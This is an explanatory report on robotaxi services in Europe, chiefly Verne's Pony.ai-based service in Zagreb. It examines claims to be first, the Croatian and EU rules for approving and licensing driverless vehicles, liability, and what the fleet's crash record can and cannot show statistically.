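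The April claim looks right if Russia is excluded, since no company elsewhere in Europe is known to have sold rides in self-driving taxis before 8 April 2026. The companies that made the claim didn't define "Europe" in their press releases. They may have meant only the European markets where they could do business, as Western companies often do, but readers who take the word geographically will include part of Russia.

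### When could the public book?

In the spring, only the 300 or so people Verne had admitted from its waiting list could book rides. Simmonds warned readers that booking wasn't yet as simple as ordering a taxi on Bolt, a ride-hailing app. At that stage, Verne's service was open to the public in about the same sense as the Yasenevo service had been.

That changed on 19 August, when anyone in Zagreb with the Uber app could be offered one of the cars. This is a better date than 8 April for when Europeans could first get a self-driving taxi without applying to join a test. The August change attracted less attention, probably because the companies had already announced a first in the spring.

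Uber's customers still get a robotaxi only by chance, because they can't request one specifically. Yandex's customers now can in Maryino and Lyublino, two districts in southeast Moscow, where a newer test service is listed as "Robotaxi" in the normal app. Up to three people over 18 can ride for one ruble, according to Агентство городских новостей «Москва»'s *Более тысячи поездок на роботакси совершено в Москве с момента запуска*. The service had completed more than 1,000 rides by 19 November, when Ведомости's *Жители Люблино и Марьино совершили более 1000 поездок на роботакси* (2026) appeared. Verne had completed more than 5,000 by October.

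### Who first drove with nobody on board?

Yandex was also early to test a car with nobody in the driver's seat. www1.ru's *"Yandex" started testing its robotaxis in autonomous mode* (2023) describes a test in Yasenevo in August 2023. A tester in the passenger seat could stop the car with a button but couldn't reach the steering wheel or pedals, so the car was somewhere between supervised and driverless.

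Two months later, Yandex moved the driver out of the car. Interfax's *Yandex launches testing of self-driving cars* (2023) describes tests in Innopolis in which a driver followed in a second vehicle and could stop the first one remotely. The report doesn't mention passengers. Without the words "with passengers", the claim in the September announcement from Zagreb would probably be false, because Yandex's tests took place almost three years earlier.

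Buses had carried passengers without a driver before that. In late 2021 the French company EasyMile received permission to run a shuttle with no staff on board on a short stretch of public road at a medical campus in Toulouse. In February 2025 WeRide, a Chinese rival of Pony.ai, announced a fully driverless minibus service in the French department of Drôme with Renault, the transport company beti and the insurer Macif.

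A month later Renault and WeRide ran a similar minibus on one of Barcelona's main boulevards and offered the public short rides. ABC News' *Driverless 'bus of the future' is tested in Barcelona* also mentions test projects in Valence, the main city of Drôme, and at Zurich airport. As the coverage of Zagreb shows, a vehicle called "driverless" in a headline may still have an attendant, so the Barcelona ride is weaker evidence than the service in Drôme.

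Popa's claim that the Zagreb rides were the first fully driverless passenger rides "anywhere in Europe" is therefore too broad. Pony.ai and Verne limited their own claim to robotaxis.

Like the minibuses, Verne's driverless cars followed a fixed route at first, and Verne invited the passengers. The obvious reason for excluding the minibus in Drôme, that a taxi goes where its passenger wants, would therefore also exclude the ride to Zagreb airport.

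A better reason is that Verne's car has a harder driving task. The minibuses are slow and can handle most problems by stopping. Verne's car travels at up to 80 kilometres an hour on ordinary roads, where it has to merge with other traffic and where stopping can be dangerous. The same model already works as a taxi across the city with an operator inside. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the driverless rides in Zagreb as a first of their own, as long as the minibuses are also acknowledged.

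WeRide's permits in Switzerland are another reason for doubt. In late 2025, most of a year before Verne removed its operators, WeRide received permission to run driverless cars in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, as part of a project with the canton and the Swiss Federal Railways. A permit only allows a company to remove the operator, and many companies keep one on board for months after receiving it. If WeRide carried passengers in the Furttal without an operator on board before 10 September 2026, the claim that Zagreb was first is wrong. No such ride is publicly known, and WeRide usually announces its successes quickly. The claim is therefore probably true, mainly because nobody has contradicted it.

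### What other companies had running in December 2026

The table lists services that have carried passengers. It shows the differences more clearly than the word "first" can.

| Service | Start | Vehicle | Who could ride | Fare | Person on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostBus, Sion | June 2016 | Small shuttle bus | Anyone | Free | Attendant |
| Yandex, Innopolis | August 2018 | Car | About 100 participants | Free | Engineer in the passenger seat |
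| Stagecoach, Edinburgh | May 2023 | Full-sized bus | Anyone | Bus fare | Driver |
| Yandex, Yasenevo (Moscow) | June 2023 | Car | Adults who had registered | 100 rubles | Test driver |
| WeRide and beti, Drôme | 2025 | Minibus | Bus passengers | Unclear | Nobody, according to WeRide |
| WeRide, Leuven | September 2025 or January 2026 | Minibus | Bus passengers | Described as commercial | Unclear; WeRide has a driverless permit |
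| Verne, paid service | April 2026 | Car | Accepted users, then Uber customers | €1.99 in Verne's app, Uber's price in Uber's | Operator |
| Verne, test rides | September 2026 | Car | Invited guests | Not on sale | Nobody |
| Yandex, Maryino and Lyublino (Moscow) | 2026 | Car | App users over 18 | 1 ruble | Test driver |

No car in the table carries paying passengers with the driver's seat empty. In Zagreb, some rides charge a fare and others run without anyone in the driver's seat. In Moscow, the test driver was still at the wheel in November because the rules required it.

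Elsewhere in Europe, WeRide, Uber and their partner AVOMO announced a robotaxi service for Madrid in June 2026. WeRide and Uber also announced a commercial service for Zurich that month. News of Spain's first Level 4 permit, which covers 20 of the Madrid partners' vehicles, came out on 10 September, the same day that Verne removed its operators in Zagreb. These are serious projects by experienced companies, but neither the announcements nor the permit shows that anyone has bought a ride.

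PostBus has moved from shuttles to robotaxis and is working with Baidu, the Chinese internet company whose Apollo Go service has given millions of robotaxi rides in China. In October 2025 the two companies presented AmiGo, a service for eastern Switzerland. They planned to start with tests and open it to the public by early 2027, so it could compete with Verne to offer Europe's first paid driverless ride.

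MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, uses a larger vehicle, an electric van. It tests self-driving versions in Hamburg with safety drivers, and wants several passengers to share each ride. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, has run trials of on-demand self-driving vehicles, also with a human at the wheel. It sees them as an addition to its buses and trains. For passengers, both services would be close to a taxi, although a shared van that makes detours for other people is also a bit like a bus. The same van could count as a robotaxi or as public transport depending on who sells the ticket, so the label is a poor guide to the technology.

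In London, the British company Wayve planned driverless trials with Uber. Waymo, which provides about half a million paid rides a week in the United States, aimed to start a fully driverless London service in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. On 5 December, almost four weeks of that quarter remained.

No company appears to have started selling driverless taxi rides in Europe by then. This is hard to prove, but a company that had done so would have had every reason to publicize it, and its competitors would have stopped claiming smaller firsts.

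The minibus in Leuven, Belgium, could be an exception if buses count. It runs for De Lijn, the Flemish public transport company, and accounts describe it as commercial. If it carries paying passengers with no attendant, Europe already has a paid driverless service. The minibus in Drôme would be an earlier example if its passengers pay.

### Which definitions make the claim true?

People who work on self-driving cars disagree about whether a car with an operator on board counts as a robotaxi. Some say it does, as long as the car drives itself and carries passengers on demand. Others say a robotaxi must run without an operator, because the point of building one is to remove the need for a driver.

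Under the loose definition, Verne's April service was the first commercial robotaxi service in Europe outside Russia. By the same definition, the car that Euronews rode in was not Europe's first robotaxi, because Yandex, Transdev and Renault had carried passengers in theirs eight years earlier.

Under the strict definition, Euronews' headline about October was probably right. Verne's test cars seem to have been the first in Europe to drive passengers on public roads with nobody else on board. But by that definition, the paid service that started in April wasn't a robotaxi service, since it has had an operator in every car. Verne's claim about April and Euronews' headline can't both be true under the same definition, and coverage that switches between definitions makes both seem true.

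The loose definition is probably more useful here. Nearly all robotaxi companies begin with an operator on board, as Waymo did when it started charging passengers in Arizona in December 2018. If "robotaxi" excluded this phase, most of the services on Europe's streets would have no convenient name. But a company that benefits from the loose definition should mention the operator whenever it claims to be first. Otherwise, reports can contradict themselves, as dpa's did when it described a "commercial driverless taxi service" and, further down, a human behind the wheel.

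Verne deserves credit for how it sells rides. Its customers have been able to travel every day, across a wide area, to places they chose, and since August they haven't needed to belong to a test group. Earlier European trials mostly offered a few stops to volunteers. Running a service like Verne's takes a lot of work that has little to do with the driving software, such as cleaning and charging cars, answering passengers' calls and persuading officials.

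The launch is less impressive as a technical advance. Pony.ai received one of China's first permits for robotaxis without safety drivers in April 2022, and it was already selling driverless rides in four Chinese cities when it began testing in Zagreb. Waymo was running some of its paid rides in Arizona without an operator in the car by the end of 2019. In April 2026, a company began selling rides with such a system in a European Union city for the first time, with a person in the car to monitor it.

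Europe has probably not yet had a paid driverless taxi ride. Verne has said it will start offering them in 2027, but Waymo will do so earlier in London if it keeps to its schedule.

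## Which laws allow a car without a driver on these roads?

To sell driverless rides in 2027, Verne needs authorities to approve the car, license the company to carry paying passengers, and allow driverless vehicles on the streets. Croatian law governs most of these steps, and EU law governs the approval of vehicle models.

Both operate within the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which Croatia belongs and which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, an amendment that took effect in July 2022, treats this requirement as met while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with a country's technical rules and its law on operating such vehicles. The exception applies only within that country.

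### What Croatia changed in 2024

Croatian law already exempted fully automated vehicles from the rule that a driver must sit in the driver's seat, but it set no conditions for testing them or using them in traffic. Croatia filled this gap at the end of 2024 by amending two acts, according to tportal's report on Zagreb's draft rules. The road traffic safety act sets rules for vehicles and people on the road, and the road transport act governs businesses that carry passengers or goods.

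The Croatian government sent the final bill for the first reform, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024), to parliament on 14 November 2024. The bill defines a fully automated vehicle as one built to move autonomously without any driver supervision. The vehicle must obey the ordinary traffic rules, carry a visible sign that it is fully automated, and stay inside the area approved for it. An owner who lets it leave that area faces a fine of €10,000 to €132,000, and the authorities temporarily seize the vehicle if this happens again.

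The bill also sets a fine of €1,000 to €5,000 for deliberately obstructing one of the cars, for example by forcing it into an unnecessary emergency stop. Without such a rule, people could block the cars for fun, since a cautious robotaxi will always give way.

The bill describes two kinds of operator, one inside the vehicle and one outside. Either may switch the driving system on or off, order the car to stop safely, change its route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is standing still. After an emergency stop, the operator may tell the system to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. That could help with a car stuck on a tram track, if enough of the system still works. In all these cases the system, not the operator, does the driving. This matches the remote help that Pejković described in March.

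Both kinds of operator need a driving licence and a professional driver's qualification, and they must be in Croatia while working. Pony.ai therefore couldn't have its staff in China do this work for the Zagreb cars.

If a vehicle causes an incident that seriously endangers safety, and no operator intervened, the interior ministry must ban that type of vehicle until the defects are fixed. The owner can challenge the ban only in court. One bad accident could therefore stop an entire fleet of identical cars on the same day.

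### The permission for the test rides

The driverless rides run under Croatia's rules for prototype tests. According to the explanatory notes to the government's bill, a company may test only on roads inside an area approved by the body that manages those roads. To leave that area, it also needs the transport ministry's prior consent.

The article is worded differently from the notes. It doesn't mention tests, it ties the approved area to the powers of local authorities, and it allows trips outside the area only for company-owned vehicles that are registered in Croatia and used for public transport. It is therefore not obvious from the bill alone how a test permit differs from a permit for regular traffic.

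Nor does the bill list the evidence that a company must submit before it removes the operator. Another EU country's plans show what such a list can look like. A draft in the Technical Regulation Information System, the EU database in which governments announce technical rules before adopting them, appears to come from Denmark. It asks applicants for:

- a description of the vehicles and a detailed test plan, including the levels of automation
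- a map of the road sections, and the traffic and weather in which the cars will drive
- a description of how the company organises the test
- a plan for collecting, storing, sharing and deleting the data
- an authorised assessor's opinion on what the test means for road safety.

The assessor's opinion is the most important document on this list because the others all come from the company. In reporting on Verne's press release, Alvarez doesn't mention an assessor or name the authority that approved the Zagreb tests. Croatia may well have required an outside opinion, but the public can't tell from Verne's announcement.

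The known limits of the tests are the route, the top speed and the choice of passengers. Vitas linked the speed limit to the test phase but did not say who set it. Verne may have chosen some of these limits itself, in which case it could relax them without anyone's permission.

The traffic safety bill doesn't forbid Verne from charging for test rides, but a company that charges passengers is a transport business and needs local approval under the road transport act. Zagreb couldn't give this approval until it adopted its traffic rules, so Verne probably couldn't have sold the driverless rides before then.

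### Why the paid rides are legally different

Verne's supervised cars most likely count as ordinary taxis with a driver, which would explain how the company could sell rides from April even if Zagreb hadn't yet opened its streets to automated transport.

Several facts suggest this. Matanović wrote that the law had required the safety operator in the paid service. This operator sits behind the wheel and can take over at any time, and a person who takes the wheel to prevent an accident is a driver in the usual sense. The "operator in the vehicle" in the government's bill never drives. Verne also started the paid rides eight months before the city proposed the rules needed to approve automated transport, which it could hardly have done if the rides had required that approval.

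Croatia's lower-level rules also treat taxis and fully automated vehicles separately. The *Pravilnik o posebnim uvjetima za vozila kojima se obavlja javni cestovni prijevoz* (2018), published in the country's official gazette, Narodne novine, has a chapter for each in the version that has applied since 31 December 2024.

A taxi company in Croatia needs a passenger transport licence, which has its own chapter in the road transport act, *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (Narodne novine, 2018). It also needs a permit from the local authority and qualified drivers. Verne's licensed operators fit into this system without much trouble.

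Taxi rules may also become stricter. In June, Hrvatski sabor (2026), the Croatian parliament, published a bill that would require companies taking orders through an app to show passengers the maximum price and planned route before they get in. This would be easy for a robotaxi service because it has to calculate the route in advance.

A supervised robotaxi can use the rules for taxis because a human operator is responsible for the driving. Without one, Verne has to rely on the newer chapter about automated vehicles, which nobody had yet used for a paid service in Zagreb.

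### How the EU approves a vehicle

Before anyone can register a car in the EU, an authority has to confirm that it meets the technical rules. For mass-produced cars, this happens through type approval under Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The maker applies in one EU country, a testing organisation examines the model, and the authority issues a certificate that is valid throughout the EU. The maker then declares that each car it builds matches the approved model.

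When only a few cars of a model exist, a country can instead inspect each one. This is quicker and cheaper for ten cars, but other countries may reject the result if their technical requirements differ. Croatia's traffic safety bill allows either route and makes one a condition for registration. It also requires a check of any parts altered afterwards, which could apply to the cars from which Verne removed the front passenger seat.

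Ordinary type approval covers things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and is designed for vehicles with a human driver. In August 2022, the European Commission therefore adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets out how to approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Verne's cars belong to the first group. Croatia took its definitions of the two operators, including the limit of 6 kilometres an hour, from this regulation.

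Under the regulation, the maker must describe where and in what conditions the system works, and what it does when it reaches the limits of those conditions. The maker must also analyse what could go wrong and show that the car can handle normal traffic, critical events such as another car cutting in, and failures of its own parts. Simulations count as evidence only if the maker shows that they predict reality well enough. Experts then check the documents and run their own tests on a track and on public roads.

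Approval also requires an audit of the maker's safety management system, which means its fixed procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and learning from incidents throughout the life of the vehicle. The maker must keep reporting on safety after the approval. These requirements matter because Pony.ai will change the software many times, and a test of one version is little evidence that the next is safe if the company works carelessly.

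The regulation lets the maker define and justify its own safety target, and gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide. Ten cars driving fourteen hours a day would need almost 200 years to cover that many hours. A maker can't prove that it meets the target by counting deaths in such a small fleet, so the authority has to judge the maker's analysis, simulations and procedures.

An EU approval would confirm that Verne's vehicle is good enough, but it still wouldn't entitle Verne to drive in Zagreb. The regulation lets each country decide where automated vehicles may operate and how they may offer transport. Zagreb and the Croatian ministries therefore decide whether Verne's vehicle may operate in the city.

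Verne also wants to build a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but Cindrić told Hina that the rules needed to put such a vehicle on the road don't exist yet (Mrazović). He gave no details. The EU regulation does cover vehicles without a driver's seat, so the obstacle may lie in Croatian rules or in how they fit with the EU regulation.

### The limit of 1,500 cars a year

Popa reported in September that the only EU-wide route for approving a fully automated car is capped at 1,500 units a year. The cap exists because the EU opened this route only for small series, a category originally meant for makers of rare cars. For passenger cars, the framework regulation applies the limit to *each type* across the whole EU. A company with two models could therefore register 3,000 cars a year, and one company's cars don't count toward another's limit.

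Popa contrasted the cap with the partners' plan for more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. The cap allows that plan, since even a single model could reach 2,000 in the second year. It doesn't affect Verne's small fleet for now, but it would constrain a company that wanted to fill several large cities quickly with one model. The cap discourages investment even before a company reaches it, because a factory line for 1,500 cars a year costs a lot per car.

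In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the European Commission said it would open type approval to unlimited series in steps, beginning with automated parking. Popa still described the cap for robotaxis as current on 11 September 2026, and it appears to have remained in place until early December.

### Rules from the United Nations

Much of the EU's technical law on cars comes from a United Nations forum in Geneva, where countries agree on common vehicle regulations. One of these, UN Regulation No. 157, has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. Verne cannot use it, because it applies to systems that operate on motorways and similar roads and rely on a human driver to take over when prompted.

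The forum has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those that need no driver, and planned to vote on it in June 2026. Like the EU regulation, the draft relies on a documented safety case, an audit of the company and reporting after the launch. New UN regulations take effect about half a year after a vote at the earliest, so even with a quick adoption, the Zagreb cars could not have been approved under this one in 2026. The regulation could eventually spare makers from proving the same things separately in Europe and Japan. China and the United States follow a different UN agreement, under which they write the common rules into their own law, so a Chinese approval of a Pony.ai system would not automatically be valid in Europe.

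### One car on its way to a paid driverless ride

BAIC doesn't sell this Arcfox model in Europe, so Verne probably can't rely on an ordinary EU type approval for cars it imports from China. It probably needs an individual approval or special plates for test vehicles. Once a car is registered and insured, Verne can use it as a taxi with an operator at the wheel. With permission to test, Verne can remove the operator on an approved route, but only for rides that nobody pays for.

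A fare-paying driverless ride needs several more steps.

| Permission | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and registration of the car | Croatian vehicle authorities | Held in some form, since the cars carry customers |
| Licence and permit for taxi rides | Licensing office and local authority | Presumably held since April |
| Tests without an operator | Road manager, in some cases also the transport ministry | Held for the route to the airport |
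| Approval of the driving system for regular use without a driver | An EU country's approval authority, or Croatia for individual cars | None announced |
| Rules that open Zagreb's streets | City of Zagreb | Proposed, not adopted |
| Approval of driverless passenger transport | City of Zagreb | Not possible until the city adopts its rules |
| Driverless traffic outside the city | Neighbouring local authority, transport ministry | No decision announced |

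The last row applies to the airport route, which Verne is testing. According to Mrazović's report, the airport is in Velika Gorica, a separate town. Zagreb can open only its own streets to driverless cars, so a customer might be able to ride across the whole city without an operator but not reach the terminal unless Velika Gorica also opens its streets. Under the government's bill, a trip beyond the approved area would also need the transport ministry's approval.

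Approval of the driving system could be harder to get than the city's consent, because the experts who examine the system have to understand software that Pony.ai developed over ten years and is still changing. The city needs to add a few lines to a traffic decision.

Croatia has prepared its own technical requirements. The *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, a draft on the government's consultation site, e-Savjetovanja, adds seven articles on fully automated vehicles to the general vehicle rules. The first requires the vehicle to drive safely in its defined area by choosing a suitable lane, direction and speed. Inspectors need a way to measure this, and the EU regulation is far more useful for that.

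### Who pays the fine, and who pays for the damage?

On a supervised ride, the police can deal with the operator as they would with any driver. On a driverless ride, the vehicle's owner is responsible for traffic offences, according to the Croatian government's bill. In Zagreb the owner is Verne, which is responsible even if Pony.ai's software caused the offence. Verne can avoid the fine if somebody tampered with the car or if another person's fault led to the offence, but it must name that person and explain what they did.

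The fines for ordinary offences are the same as for private drivers plus €230, which is not much for a company that has raised over €100 million. The more effective penalties are the ban on a whole vehicle type and the fines for destroying evidence. The fine is between €50,000 and €132,000 for deleting data from an incident, and €132,000 for deleting the stored video. These sums make sense because in an empty car the recordings replace a driver's testimony.

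Verne must keep the data for 30 days and the video for 90, or longer if they serve as evidence in legal proceedings. Thirty days is short, since a cyclist who spends a month in hospital after a collision might not have hired a lawyer by then. The police normally secure the data after a serious crash, but after a minor one the injured person may have to act quickly.

According to the bill's explanatory notes, it includes rules on liability for accidents, but its articles deal only with offences, so general Croatian law governs compensation. The owner's compulsory insurance pays first. Croatian courts treat a moving car as a dangerous thing. Its owner is liable to an injured pedestrian or passenger even if the owner wasn't careless, so it hardly matters to these victims whether a human or a computer was driving.

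When two moving cars collide, Croatian law divides the damage according to fault. If a robotaxi brakes needlessly because its software misread a shadow, and another car runs into it, a court has to decide what counts as fault by the company. It could look at whether Verne maintained the car, installed updates and stayed inside the operating area. If neither side is at fault, the owners normally share the damage equally.

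Verne or its insurer can then try to recover the money from the makers of the car or the driving system. Contracts between the companies probably settle much of this in advance. An injured person can also sue a maker directly for a defective product. If the maker is outside the EU, the company that imported the product, which could be Verne, is liable as well.

A directive adopted in 2024 will soon make EU product law more favourable to victims. It makes clear that software is a product, and allows courts to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Most of the ten or so cars already in Zagreb are therefore not covered, but the larger fleet that Verne plans for 2027 should be.

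### Are national test permits a good idea?

Supporters of national permits can point to how quickly Croatia moved. It changed its laws at the end of 2024, and less than two years later a car drove to Zagreb's airport without an operator. A full EU approval requires evidence for the whole operating area before the service carries customers, but a test permit can begin with a single road. The company learns how local drivers react while the authorities work out what to ask for next. If something goes wrong, few people are exposed and the permit is easy to withdraw.

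Local tests also reveal problems that paperwork in another country cannot, such as the needless slowing that Verne's operator reported in March.

The main argument against the permits is that scrutiny varies by country. A road manager knows its junctions and roadworks, but has no particular reason to understand neural networks. One country may require an independent assessor while its neighbour trusts the company's own documents, and companies are free to start in the country with the least demanding checks. Croatia also has an interest in Verne's success, because it supported the project with a recovery plan grant. The Zagreb permit can't serve as proof of safety as long as outsiders don't know what Verne had to demonstrate to get it, though none of this means that it was granted carelessly.

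The other weakness is that the permission ends at the Slovenian border, about 25 kilometres from Zagreb. Avto-magazin's *Vrtovec napoveduje veliko prometno spremembo* (2026) reports that, four days after the first driverless rides, the Slovenian government announced it would change its rules to allow robotaxi services. Verne would have to apply again in Slovenia for the same car and software.

Such permits are a sensible way to put ten cars on one route, but they would be wasteful for thousands of cars in many countries. A shared European examination would probably also be stricter than a single small country can manage. Local permits can come first and EU approval later, if authorities treat the data from the local tests as evidence for that approval. Verne and Pony.ai would then have to hand over data on their failures as well as their successful rides.

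## How safe is the service, and what would prove it?

Verne's cars have been in two publicly known collisions since the service began in April. The company says its car was stopped at a red light both times when another car hit it. The fleet has driven far too little to show whether it is safer than human drivers. The comparison would require millions of kilometres of driving and much more data from Verne than it has given in its announcements.

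In early May, Cindrić told AFP that no collisions had been reported over tens of thousands of kilometres, according to the agency's report in The Star. A dpa report on Newswav repeated the statement on 7 May, but both agencies relied on the company for it.

The September press release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, put the distance at more than 200,000 kilometres but didn't mention collisions. The earliest publicly known crash happened in November, so those kilometres may well have been collision-free.

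The 200,000 kilometres may also include stretches that an operator drove by hand. Alvarez called them autonomous, but the press release says only that the fleet logged them "in operations". Pony.ai's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), again give "more than 200,000" for the period up to 31 October. If the fleet had kept up its earlier pace of about 1,300 kilometres a day, it would have reached roughly 265,000 by then, so the published figure is probably a rounded minimum.

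### Two crashes at red lights

The first known crash happened on 22 November at the junction of Avenija Marina Držića and Ulica kneza Branimira, near Zagreb's main bus station. One car hit another while overtaking, and the impact threw the second car towards the robotaxi, according to Oslobođenje's *Rimčev robotaksi učestvovao u sudaru u Zagrebu* (2026). Verne said its car had minor damage. The police reported that three cars were involved and no one was injured.

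An operator was probably on board, since the junction is several kilometres north of the airport route where the driverless tests began. On the day of the crash, *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea* (Butinović and Matanović, 2026) reported that those involved had moved their vehicles off the road. Verne's remote staff can't drive the robotaxi, so this also suggests that somebody was there to drive it.

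The second crash, on the evening of 8 December, involved a driverless car on a test run between Buzin and the airport. The car was empty and had stopped at a red light in Velika Gorica when an Audi hit it from behind and pushed it into the car in front. Four cars were involved and one person went to hospital, according to Večernji list's *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi razbijen nakon što se Audi zabio u njega*.

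The Bosnian daily Oslobođenje mixed up the two crashes in an article published that same evening. It gave the date and place of the first but added Mate Rimac's statement that the car was empty, which Večernji list linked to the second.

If Verne's account is right, the driving system did nothing wrong in either case. A human driver waiting at the same light would almost certainly have been hit too. Verne's account of the second crash still needs checking, because a robotaxi that brakes late and hard for a light can surprise the driver behind it. The car's recordings should show how long it had been stopped before it was hit. Verne promised to give the police all relevant recordings and data, and the police were still examining the scene when Večernji list published its report.

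The recordings could also show what the car did after the crash. A driver whose car has been hit switches on the hazard lights, checks whether anyone is hurt and calls an ambulance. An empty car can do only part of this, and the rest depends on how quickly Verne's staff notice the crash and get there. The accounts of the Velika Gorica crash don't mention how long that took.

Fault was also disputed after an earlier incident caught on video. Traffic expert Marušić argued in Večernji list's *Prometni stručnjak analizirao incident s robotaksijem* that the video should not automatically be presented as showing an error by the robotaxi. Marušić also wanted the other driver's conduct examined, and the headline quotes the view that this driver acted on purpose. A short video rarely settles such a question, but the car's own data on the speed and position of everything around it often could.

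### What 200,000 kilometres can show

If the cars did drive 200,000 kilometres without a collision, they could have been very safe or lucky. Statisticians distinguish between the two by calculating the highest true crash rate at which such a record would still be plausible.

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of having none in *n* kilometres is

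P(no crash) = e^(−*rn*)

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A clean record of *n* kilometres therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above

*r* = 3/*n*

For 200,000 kilometres, the upper limit is 15 crashes per million kilometres, or about one every 67,000 kilometres. At that rate, someone who drives 11,000 kilometres a year would crash about every six years. The May claim of "tens of thousands" of kilometres is weaker evidence. If it meant 30,000 kilometres, it ruled out only rates above 100 crashes per million kilometres.

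By 8 December the fleet had been in two known crashes and had probably driven about 315,000 kilometres, if it kept up its earlier pace. With two crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, which raises the upper limit to 20 crashes per million kilometres. The same method gives a lower limit of about 1 per million, and the true rate could plausibly be almost anywhere between the two.

A rough estimate of the crash rate for human drivers in Croatia falls inside this range. The police record a little over 30,000 crashes a year, about 10,000 of them with injuries or deaths. If the country's roughly 2.3 million vehicles average 11,000 kilometres a year, together they drive about 25 billion kilometres. A typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in about 2 recorded crashes per million kilometres, including about 0.7 with injuries or deaths.

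| | Human average in Croatia, per million km | Expected in 315,000 km at that rate | Verne's known crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes recorded by police | about 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Crashes with injuries | about 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |

Both columns count every crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it. It would be unfair to exclude crashes where Verne's car was not at fault without doing the same for human drivers, many of whom are also hit while stopped at a light.

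The numbers in the table are too small to mean much, even though they look bad for Verne. An average driver who covered 315,000 kilometres would have about a one in seven chance of being in two or more recorded crashes. Verne's cars also drive in a city, where minor collisions are more common per kilometre than on a motorway, so the human crash rate they should be compared with is probably higher. The record gives no good reason to think the cars are either more dangerous or safer than human drivers.

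Showing a crash rate below 1 per million kilometres would require 3 million kilometres without a crash, or about 136,000 runs of a 22-kilometre route. Ten cars each making 20 runs a day would need almost two years, and a single crash, even one caused by someone else, would end the crash-free record.

A realistic test has to allow for some crashes. Suppose the system is in half as many injury crashes as the average Croatian driver, or 0.35 per million kilometres. It would then have about six in 17 million kilometres, just few enough to show that its rate is lower than the human one. At its present pace the fleet would need 36 years to drive that far, and the 30 cars planned for 2027 would need about 12. A fleet in a single city could not realistically drive far enough to test the death rate. Croatia has roughly one road death per 100 million kilometres, so even showing that the service matches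 that rate would take 300 million kilometres without a death.

The formula also assumes that the crash rate stays the same. Pony.ai keeps changing the software, so a crash count over three years combines results from many versions, and the older kilometres gradually become less useful as evidence.

### The operators' part in the record

Operators have supervised nearly all of the distance driven so far, so the crash record reflects the driving system and the operators together. If an operator brakes in time to prevent a crash, the record won't include the system's failure.

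Cindrić told AFP that most rides needed no intervention, which could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. Mrazović reported more than 5,000 rides by October. If one in twenty had needed help, operators would have intervened in about 250. Many of those interventions would not have been needed to prevent a crash, since operators are supposed to take over when in doubt. But if just five had prevented a collision, the system would have had more crashes without operators than the fleet has had in total.

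Developers estimate whether an intervention was necessary by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator without the operator's action. If the simulated car stops in time, the intervention was unnecessary. If it hits something, they count a crash that the operator prevented. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, but it is far more informative than the number of interventions alone.

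Some faults never lead to an intervention, like the needless slowing that the operator reported in the March video EVwire described. Verne should therefore have a long list of mistakes too mild to require braking, and that list would be one of the best sources on how the software is improving.

Operators are an imperfect safeguard too, because people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that almost never needs intervention. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator was streaming a video on a phone. Removing the operator removes this weakness, but the system has to handle every case in which an attentive operator would have helped.

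The companies haven't said in their announcements how far the cars have driven without an operator. Even at 20 runs of 22 kilometres every day since 10 September, they would have covered only about 39,000 kilometres by the crash in Velika Gorica. The true figure may be much lower. Driverless trips make up at most a small fraction of the overall record, which was already too short to show how safe the service is.

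### Waymo's much longer record

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to June 2026, and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo's cars had driven well over a thousand times as far as Verne's fleet has.

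Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of who caused them and divides the total by the distance driven. It compares this rate with one for human drivers, which it calculates from police records in the areas where its cars operate and raises somewhat because people don't report every crash. The crash in Velika Gorica would count as an injury crash for Verne under this method, although nobody was in the robotaxi.

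Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. American companies have to report crashes of their automated cars to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo also publishes the distances its cars drive and the data behind its comparison, so researchers can repeat the calculation with other assumptions.

Its main weakness is that it compares Waymo with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and they cause a large share of serious crashes. Beating it is valuable, since those people are on the road, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi may care more about how a sober professional drives. An 82 percent advantage is so large that Waymo would probably outperform sober professionals too, though by less. The effect on deaths remains uncertain even at this distance, because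 at the American average of a little more than one death per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three.

In November 2026, Waymo also had problems that weren't apparent from its crash statistics. Several of its cars drove into a construction closure on a Californian freeway, and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its service on city streets continued. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

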